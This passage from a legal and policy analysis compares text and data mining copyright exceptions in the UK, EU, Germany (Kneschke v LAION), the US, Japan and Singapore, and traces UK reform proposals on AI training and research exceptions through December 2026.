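The UK rule is also narrower for universities that work with companies. The European Union intended Article 3 to cover research organisations in public-private partnerships and to let them use a private partner's tools. An organisation falls outside Article 3 if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to its results. Funding one doctoral student would rarely give a company that much influence over a university. Under section 29A, researchers have to ask whether the student's project has a commercial purpose.

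A UK team that copies most of a publisher's platform may infringe the database right, but both EU exceptions cover that right. Article 3 also allows researchers to keep their copies for research, including to verify results, if they store them securely. In *Articles 3-4*, a guide representing the views of two groups that campaign for users, White and Bogataj Jančič treat keeping copies as the main difference between the EU exceptions, because neither a contract nor a technical measure can prevent it.

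EU law also deals better with technical barriers. Publishers may protect their networks, but only as far as necessary, and governments must act if technical measures stop people using the exception, even for works supplied on demand over the internet. The UK's complaint procedure excludes most of these works, which is why the 2015 complaint about a CAPTCHA failed. The German government can't reject a blocked researcher's complaint just because the journal is online, though she may still not get her papers quickly.

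### Kneschke v LAION

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion entries for AI training. Each entry contains a link to an online image and a description of it, but not the image itself. To build the dataset, LAION took links and descriptions from an American dataset and downloaded the images in the second half of 2021. Its software discarded images that matched their descriptions poorly, and LAION recorded the links and descriptions of the rest.

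One download was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued LAION for copying the photograph. His claim concerned the making of the dataset, not the training of a model or its output (IPWatchdog, *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception*, 2024).

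The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION on 27 September 2024 under section 60d of Germany's Copyright Act, the research exception that implements Article 3. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but that both of Germany's mining exceptions justified the copy, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

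Under the general exception, section 44b, the court regarded the picture as lawfully accessible because it was available online. Checking whether a description fits an image produces information, so it counted as mining. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether training a generative model on the dataset would also be mining. The agency's ban was not a valid opt-out, because German law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could read a ban written in ordinary language. A photographer whose picture was copied today might do better on this point. Cornelißen reports Szpunar's view that a website's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

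The court accepted LAION as a research organisation under the research exception. It treated making the dataset as applied research because the work was methodical, verifiable and aimed at future knowledge. Commercial AI developers could also use the dataset, but the court saw this as a normal result of making it available to everyone. The hypothetical team could cite this reasoning in Germany if a publisher objected that businesses might use its model. In the UK, the reasoning would support the team's argument about non-commercial purpose, but it would not bind a UK court.

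The appeal court allowed a further appeal, according to heise online's *AI Training*, and the Federal Court of Justice heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left open whether an exception justified it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer said that mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining. Kneschke's argument looks weak, since the German definition covers analysing "one or more" works and LAION repeated the comparison billions of times.

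The Federal Court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), but it could refer questions to the EU's highest court, which would delay the outcome. Even if LAION wins, the team's German partner would have to justify keeping a million papers and training on them, because LAION published only links and the Hamburg appeal court did not rule on training.

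### US fair use

The United States has no exception specifically for mining. Under section 107 of its Copyright Act, a court decides whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

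Academic text mining in the United States relies mainly on two appeal decisions about scanned books. In Authors Guild v HathiTrust (June 2014), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a group of university libraries to copy whole books for a full-text search tool. In October 2015, the same court allowed Google to do much the same for Google Books, which also lets researchers track how often words appear over time.

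An older case is less helpful to people who copy scientific papers. In 1994 the same court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence. Publishers now sell licences for mining and AI training, so they can make a similar argument about lost income. A university team would answer that it has no commercial purpose and that, unlike Texaco's scientists, it isn't copying the papers to read them.

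The first US rulings on AI training came in 2025. On 11 February a federal judge in Delaware decided that Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had not made fair use of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points when it used them to train a competing legal search tool. The judge limited his reasoning to non-generative AI, the kind Ross had built, and Ross appealed.

On 23 June Judge William Alsup in California held, in Bartz v Anthropic, that training language models on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. On 25 June, in Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of market harm. He thought that training on protected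 works without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

These were trial-court rulings, which other judges need not follow. In March 2026 the UK Government still described training in the United States, the EU and Japan as lawful "or argued to be lawful" under certain conditions, and noted that American litigation was increasing. A US university team that trains on papers from its own subscriptions has a good case for fair use, but it can't be as sure in advance as a German university relying on Article 3. The US team's library contracts may also take fair use away.

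### Japan and Singapore

Japan's rule, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, has applied since January 2019. It allows people to use a work in any way necessary if they don't intend to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. Using software to count the words in a novel, unlike reading it, is not enjoyment in this sense. Companies may rely on the rule, as may someone who passes a corpus to another team for analysis.

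Japan's exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Some journal publishers sell access for this purpose, so a team that copied their collections without paying would be taking a risk. The exception also doesn't cover a system built to reproduce the authors' wording for people to read.

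Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 comes closer to naming AI training. Section 243 defines computational data analysis to include using a work as an example to improve how a computer program functions, and it gives training image-recognition software as an illustration. Whether training counts as analysis is therefore much easier to resolve than under section 29A, though the definition doesn't settle every question about generative models. In a report proposing reforms, the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) separately examined the use of a work's expressive elements, as well as outsourcing and the exception's territorial scope.

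Singapore's exception covers commercial analysis, and contract terms that exclude it are void. The exception requires lawful access, so a developer may not bypass a paywall. Researchers may give their copies to others to verify the results or for collaborative research. If the UK had the same rule, the hypothetical team could send its corpus to another laboratory that wanted to check its findings.

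### Which country's law applies

Copyright is territorial, so whether a copy is lawful depends on the law of the place where someone makes it. Section 16 of the UK's 1988 Act gives owners control over certain acts "in the United Kingdom". The nationalities of the researcher and the publisher don't matter. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

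A stored file is normally copied where the server is. If a researcher in Manchester instructs a server in Frankfurt to download a paper, the server makes its copy in Germany. A publisher might argue that she also acted in the UK by giving the instruction, but the stronger view is that German law governs that copy. If she then saves the file to her laptop, she makes another copy in the UK. A university that uses cloud storage should find out where the provider keeps the files, because US law would apply to copies made in a data centre in Virginia.

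The EU directive treats online teaching as happening in the school's home country, but has no such rule for text and data mining. A German university working with a French partner therefore has to check both countries' laws, even though both implement the same directive.

### The partnership with the German university

If the two universities each download the papers to their own servers, the British team relies on section 29A and the German team on section 60d. The German team needs its own lawful access to the papers, but does not need a separate defence to database right.

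Sending copies from the UK to a partner in Germany without the copyright owners' permission would break section 29A's ban on transfer, even if German law let the partner make the same copies itself.

Sending files from Germany to the UK is easier. Section 60d lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. They must end this access when the joint work or the checking is over. The British team makes new copies in the UK when it downloads the files, and section 29A can cover these if the team has lawful access to the papers. The UK ban on transfer applies only to copies made under section 29A, so it shouldn't apply to copies the partner made in Germany. A publisher could argue that the German university is communicating the papers to the public in the UK, though a small, closed research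 group is arguably not "the public". The two universities should take legal advice before relying on this route for 600,000 subscription papers.

German and British research partners can avoid moving files by letting the British researchers log in to the German server and take away only their results. German law then governs the stored copies. If text appears on a screen in Manchester, UK law applies to the temporary copies the computer there makes, but these should cause little difficulty if the researcher already has access to the paper.

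When a researcher moves to another country, that country's law governs only the copies she makes after she arrives. Chris Hartgerink, the Dutch doctoral student whose downloads Elsevier and Wiley blocked, considered moving his mining to Cambridge. He told Research Consulting in 2016 that "because I am then geographically relocated I am allowed to do it". UK law would have governed downloads to a computer in Cambridge, so he was right, provided he met the exception's other conditions. Taking the files home on a laptop would not have transferred them to anyone else, but each backup he made in the Netherlands would have needed a justification under Dutch law. A Dutch university researcher has less reason to move now, because Article 3 applies in the Netherlands.

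For the hypothetical team, Germany is probably the better place to keep a shared corpus, but not necessarily to train the model. The Munich court's ruling against OpenAI suggests that weights containing memorised text may infringe copyright in Germany even if the developer built the training set lawfully. Training in the UK wouldn't remove that risk altogether, because the German partner would copy the weights by downloading them.

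## Proposals to widen, narrow or keep the exception

Section 29A's non-commercial limit comes from an EU directive that stopped binding the UK at the end of 2020. Ministers have since proposed a much wider exception twice, in 2022 and 2024, and dropped it both times after the creative industries objected. Researchers had asked for a more modest change, which the government is now considering as a "focused exception".

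### The 2021 consultation and the 2022 plan

In October 2021 the Intellectual Property Office opened a consultation on AI, copyright and patents. The Office asked whether to keep the mining rules unchanged, improve licensing, extend section 29A to commercial research and databases, or create an exception for any purpose, with or without an opt-out for owners. Extending section 29A would have helped universities that work with companies and removed the database right as a separate obstacle.

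In June 2022 the government chose the widest option instead. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work or database mine it for any purpose. Owners could have charged for access, but they could not have opted out or charged for a mining licence. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected that AI companies would use their work to build competing products without paying for it. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the government to pause the plan, and on 1 February George Freeman, the science minister, told MPs that it would not go ahead.

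The government dropped the extension to commercial research along with the wider plan, which would have given a company much more freedom to build a music generator from other people's songs. In August 2023 the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee also recommended against a broad exception. The government tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree a voluntary code, but announced in February 2024 that they had failed.

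### The opt-out proposal of December 2024

The Labour government elected in July 2024 started again and consulted on four options. It preferred option 3, which resembled the EU's general text and data mining exception. The support figures come from the UK Government's March 2026 report.

| Option | What it would have meant for mining | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Section 29A stays as it is | 10% |
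| 1. Strengthen copyright | Licences for AI training in all cases; existing exceptions possibly clarified or narrowed | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | Lowest of the four |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Mining for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right | 3% |

The opt-out's main opponents were creators, who thought too few people would manage to use it, and AI developers, several of whom feared that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be of little use. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, photographers and others, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large numbers of works. OpenAI warned that if owners could reserve their rights at any time, it would have to recheck its data before each training run.

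The proposal offered little to university teams doing non-commercial research, because section 29A already lets them mine works whose owners have opted out. A team with a commercial partner would have gained access only to journals whose publishers had not opted out, and many scientific publishers already print notices reserving their mining rights. Some respondents also wanted the new exception, if it went ahead, to be the only one that allowed data mining, which would have let publishers withdraw their journals from academic mining altogether.

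### What the response figures show

The consultation received 10,110 responses through the government's online survey and 1,410 by email. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters and survey answers that campaigners had circulated. Officials counted each of these as a separate response. The number of template letters depends partly on how well a campaign is organised, though the people who send them may sincerely agree with them.

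The respondents were not selected to represent the public, the creative industries or researchers. The figures are good evidence that many creators strongly opposed the government's plan. They don't show that 81% of any wider group wanted stronger copyright, or what most scientists thought about mining.

The 81% also doesn't show support for narrowing section 29A. Option 1 combined several measures, and its supporters mainly wanted AI companies to disclose their training data so that copyright owners could enforce the existing law. Few respondents asked for new restrictions on the research exception, often because they thought it was already narrow enough.

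### How the 2025 Act led to a report

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. The House of Lords tried to amend it to require AI companies to be open about their use of copyright works, but the Commons repeatedly removed those requirements. By 2 June 2025, AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue" on the bill, a minister told peers (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

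Because of opposition to the opt-out plan, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* obliged ministers to publish updates on their work, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Section 135 required an economic assessment of the four options, and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Neither section changed the exception.

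The government set up four expert working groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creatives, according to a minister's progress statement to the UK Parliament. The groups included academics, but none was specifically about research. Their subjects reflect the dispute in Parliament, which was mainly between AI companies and the creative industries.

### Whether section 29A is still fit for purpose

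The UK Government asked in Question 28 of the consultation whether the research exception remained fit for purpose. It reported in March 2026 that many respondents had pointed to the exception's limited scope, particularly the non-commercial condition and the duty to acknowledge sources. CREATe, the Glasgow copyright centre, said the exception contributed to uncertainty at every stage of AI research and development.

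The government concluded that section 29A and the temporary-copies exception were not "a significant obstacle to licensing in the UK", and that restricting them could have unintended consequences for researchers and technology firms. It based this on respondents' views and did not measure how much licensing income publishers had lost. The conclusion is still plausible, since few copyright owners had asked for the exceptions to be narrowed.

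An exception that does little harm to licensing can still be too narrow for research. If a university abandons a project because a company is involved, publishers lose nothing, so the government's test would not show a problem. The finding of little harm is therefore a good reason not to narrow section 29A, but it is little help in deciding whether to widen it.

In the report, the government also said it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, and declined to pursue one without an opt-out. It promised to gather more evidence before changing copyright law.

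### The focused exception for science and research

Respondents who wanted something other than the four options most often favoured an exception limited to certain uses. The government outlined a possible version for science and research, which could allow copying to develop or use a model as an analytical tool, but not to generate content that competes with the works copied. For example, a researcher could fine-tune an existing model on a collection of papers, or use a system that finds relevant papers and cites them accurately. The exception would not cover training general-purpose models. A separate version could cover uses in the public interest, such as software that detects harmful material online.

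Such an exception could be wider or narrower than section 29A, depending on its wording. The government mentioned "new commercial applications" of research as a possible benefit, so it may be willing to relax the non-commercial condition, although it did not commit to this. If it relaxed the condition, the hypothetical team would no longer have to worry about whether a company's funding made its doctoral student's research commercial.

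However, the same team wants to train a language model that can both analyse and generate text. Section 29A arguably covers that training because it does not restrict what a model may generate. If a focused exception replaced section 29A and covered only analytical tools, the team might be free to work with companies but lose the right to train its model. To avoid this, the government would need to keep section 29A alongside the new exception, or write the new exception to cover research on generative models.

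The lawful access condition could create a similar difficulty. The government ruled out pirated copies, expected copyright owners to control access with technical tools, and thought that good practice on technical standards could help define lawful access. If a website's instruction to keep AI crawlers out denied researchers lawful access, publishers would in effect have an opt-out that section 29A does not give them.

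The government expected the exception to have little effect on the market for licensed datasets, especially those used to generate "lookalike" outputs. This is more plausible for songs than for journal articles, because record companies don't depend on scientists for their income, while universities and research companies are the main customers for scientific journals. An exception for commercial research could therefore reduce publishers' sales of mining licences to drug companies even if no model imitated an article.

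The outline also leaves out two problems that research groups face: the database right and the ban on sending a corpus to a partner. A wider exception would not by itself make downloading faster. The Cambridge conservation team, for example, already had lawful access to the papers it wanted but still lost months to CAPTCHAs and negotiations with publishers.

### The case for widening the exception

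Research bodies mostly want a wider definition of research. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted section 29A to cover partnerships with companies, peer review and checks on accuracy, and to stay open to everyone. Changing the definition wouldn't be enough for peer reviewers, because section 29A would still forbid a research team to send them its copies. Parliament would also have to amend the ban on transfer. German and Singaporean law both allow some sharing for verification.

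Emily Hudson of the University of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested that reform should support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than "look-alike essays … and images". They proposed clarifying or expanding the exceptions for text and data mining and for fair dealing in research. Their distinction addresses creators' strongest objection, that AI companies use their work to compete with them.

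A distinction between extracting facts and generating text is harder to apply to a language model, because one model can do both. A research team's model might extract melting points from a million chemistry papers and also write a passable review article. A court would have to decide whether the team's purpose when it copied the papers was enough to qualify for the exception, or whether the exception also depended on how people later used the model. Limiting the model's permitted uses might be a workable compromise, but the team could not enforce those limits once it had published the weights.

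Life-science companies want to be able to mine for commercial purposes. The BioIndustry Association told the government that its members were unsure which datasets they could use with AI, and that this particularly affected small and medium-sized firms, which make up 75% of its membership. It also argued that human and machine readers should be treated alike. This argument has some force, because a company already pays to read a subscription journal.

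A publisher can reply that it set the subscription price for people who read a few hundred papers, not for software that extracts the useful facts from the whole collection. If the exception were widened, it could raise that price. Drug companies might then pay about as much as before, but for subscriptions instead of mining licences, while small firms and universities could find the journals less affordable. Even so, a company would no longer need separate permission for each project, and the time saved might matter more to a small firm than the fee.

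CREATe proposes that duties to license works and disclose sources begin only at market entry, so nobody would have to classify research as commercial or non-commercial at the start. A university spin-out could test whether an idea worked before paying for licences, which would suit researchers who don't know where a project will lead.

The main difficulty with this proposal is that a company would negotiate licences after building its model. A company that has spent three years building a model can't easily remove one publisher's papers from it, so the publisher could demand a very high price or refuse to license them at all. The company would face this problem with every publisher in the corpus. Parliament could prevent it by setting the fee or giving owners a right to payment but no veto, but then it would have to decide what a fair payment was. The government has already noted how difficult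 this would be for a general statutory licence.

"Market entry" also needs a definition. A drug company might mine journals to find a promising compound and sell the resulting medicine ten years later, without ever selling the model. If selling the medicine counts as market entry, the publisher waits a decade to be paid. If it doesn't, the company never has to pay, although drug companies are among the most likely buyers of mining licences. CREATe's plan works better for companies that sell AI models than for those that use AI to discover something else.

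### The case for keeping or clarifying the present limits

Publishers and authors argue that licensing is growing and that further exceptions would undermine it. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were actively discussing it. This suggests interest in licensing, but the figure combines signed agreements with talks that may not lead to a deal. The Society of Authors said that the government's proposals were themselves harming the market by creating uncertainty. RELX wanted clearer guidance on commercialising models trained under section 29A.

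Most of the evidence on licensing is about AI companies, and research groups may not be able to get licences as easily. A university may need permission from hundreds of publishers for a project that will earn nothing, which was the original reason for section 29A. A collective licence covering many publishers would address this problem better than individual deals. If companies could buy one at a reasonable price, the case for extending the exception to them would be weaker.

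Some copyright owners also argue that international law rules out a broad exception. The British Copyright Council told the government that options 2 and 3 would fail the three-step test, which limits the exceptions a country may create. That argument is disputable, because Singapore is bound by the same test and has a broad mining exception. A research exception would be easier to defend because it is narrower and can exclude uses that compete with the original works. It would be harder to defend if it covered commercial research and publishers could show that they already sold licences for such research.

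The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published another report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, on 6 March 2026. In *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, the law firm Slaughter and May calls it "very much a pro-copyright report" that favours licensing and payment over broad exceptions. According to the UK Parliament's inquiry page, *AI and copyright*, the committee had set out to investigate how creators could reserve and enforce their rights, what AI developers should disclose and how licensing could work. The committee's objections to a broad exception for AI training don't necessarily apply to a narrow one for scientific research, but they make it likely that peers would examine any new exception closely for ways AI companies could exploit it.

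### The economic evidence

The government published its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2026), on the same day as the March report. In it, the government does not put a monetary value on the costs and benefits of the four options or choose between them. The assessment also leaves out the focused exception, because the government thought the idea needed more work before anyone could assess it. As with section 29A in 2012, officials have no estimate of what a wider exception for research would be worth.

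The large figures in the assessment describe AI and the creative industries in general. It cites an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that AI adoption could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth. The government calls this estimate highly uncertain and equates it to between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030. Companies can adopt AI trained abroad without a change to UK copyright law, so a new exception could not account for the whole amount.

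The forecast for AI firms is even less informative, because it does not isolate any effect of copyright. The government expects these firms to contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030, up from about £12 billion in 2024. That range comes from assuming that the sector grows by between 10% and 40% a year, which over six years would turn £12 billion into between about £21 billion and £90 billion.

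People often contrast the creative industries with the much smaller AI sector. The assessment values the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024, of which £62 billion comes from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. The remaining £84 billion is still seven times the size of the AI sector. Universities belong to neither group, so these totals are a poor guide to what researchers would gain from a wider exception.

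Surveys of creators show that they are worried and often don't know what has happened to their work, but the surveys can't establish how much of it AI companies have used. In one by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% of respondents said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In another, by a collecting society for artists, only 22% identified that their work had been used for training, and 63% were unsure. The surveys covered different people, and both organisations act for creators.

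The assessment describes UK copyright law as "a significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models, and cites the fact that no frontier models are known to be trained in UK data centres. That is consistent with the claim, but developers also choose locations for their energy prices, computing capacity and access to investment, so the absence of training doesn't show how much copyright contributes. It is even weaker evidence of how copyright affects a university that fine-tunes a small model on journal articles.

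The government has commissioned research on how creative businesses license work to AI companies and use AI themselves. It is also paying for a study of the AI sector that will cover how copyright affects "specific areas of UK strength". To judge a research exception, it would need to know how many projects universities have abandoned or delayed, what publishers charge companies for mining, and how much of that income they would lose. Researchers could repeat the Wellcome Trust's malaria exercise for a small drug company, comparing the cost of asking individual publishers for permission with the price of a collective licence.

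### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, section 29A remains in force and the government has no bill to change it. The government told the Lords committee on 15 May that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, called the opt-out plan "unworkable" and welcomed the government's confirmation that it no longer preferred that plan, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

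A change of prime minister in July made it less clear who was in charge of the policy. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, 2026). Burnham appointed Kanishka Narayan, who works from the Cabinet Office, as the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet, but the announcement did not mention intellectual property (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). The culture department has a "Creative Industries and AI" team (DCMS, *Senior Management Structure (Interim)*, 2026).

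A third department, for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, answered a petition on copyright in August. The petition, Edward Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the works they train on, and had attracted more than 10,000 signatures. The department replied that the government was still considering greater transparency and would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable. It listed work on labelling, digital replicas and licensing, but did not mention the focused exception. (The petition was not about research, so the omission doesn't show that the government has dropped the idea.)

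On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked for a reply by 30 October. None is known, though Murray may have sent one that the committee has not published. On 30 November another minister told MPs that the AI minister was leading a taskforce on the government's AI strategy, but his answer was about jobs and did not settle who was responsible for copyright (Fookes and Western, *Labour Market*, 2026).

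Dinenage's other questions were about digital replicas, labelling, collective licensing, creators' control over their work and creators' place in the government's AI strategy. She did not ask about section 29A or the promised evidence on a research exception. The government has set no date for finishing that work, and any bill would first need a full impact assessment.
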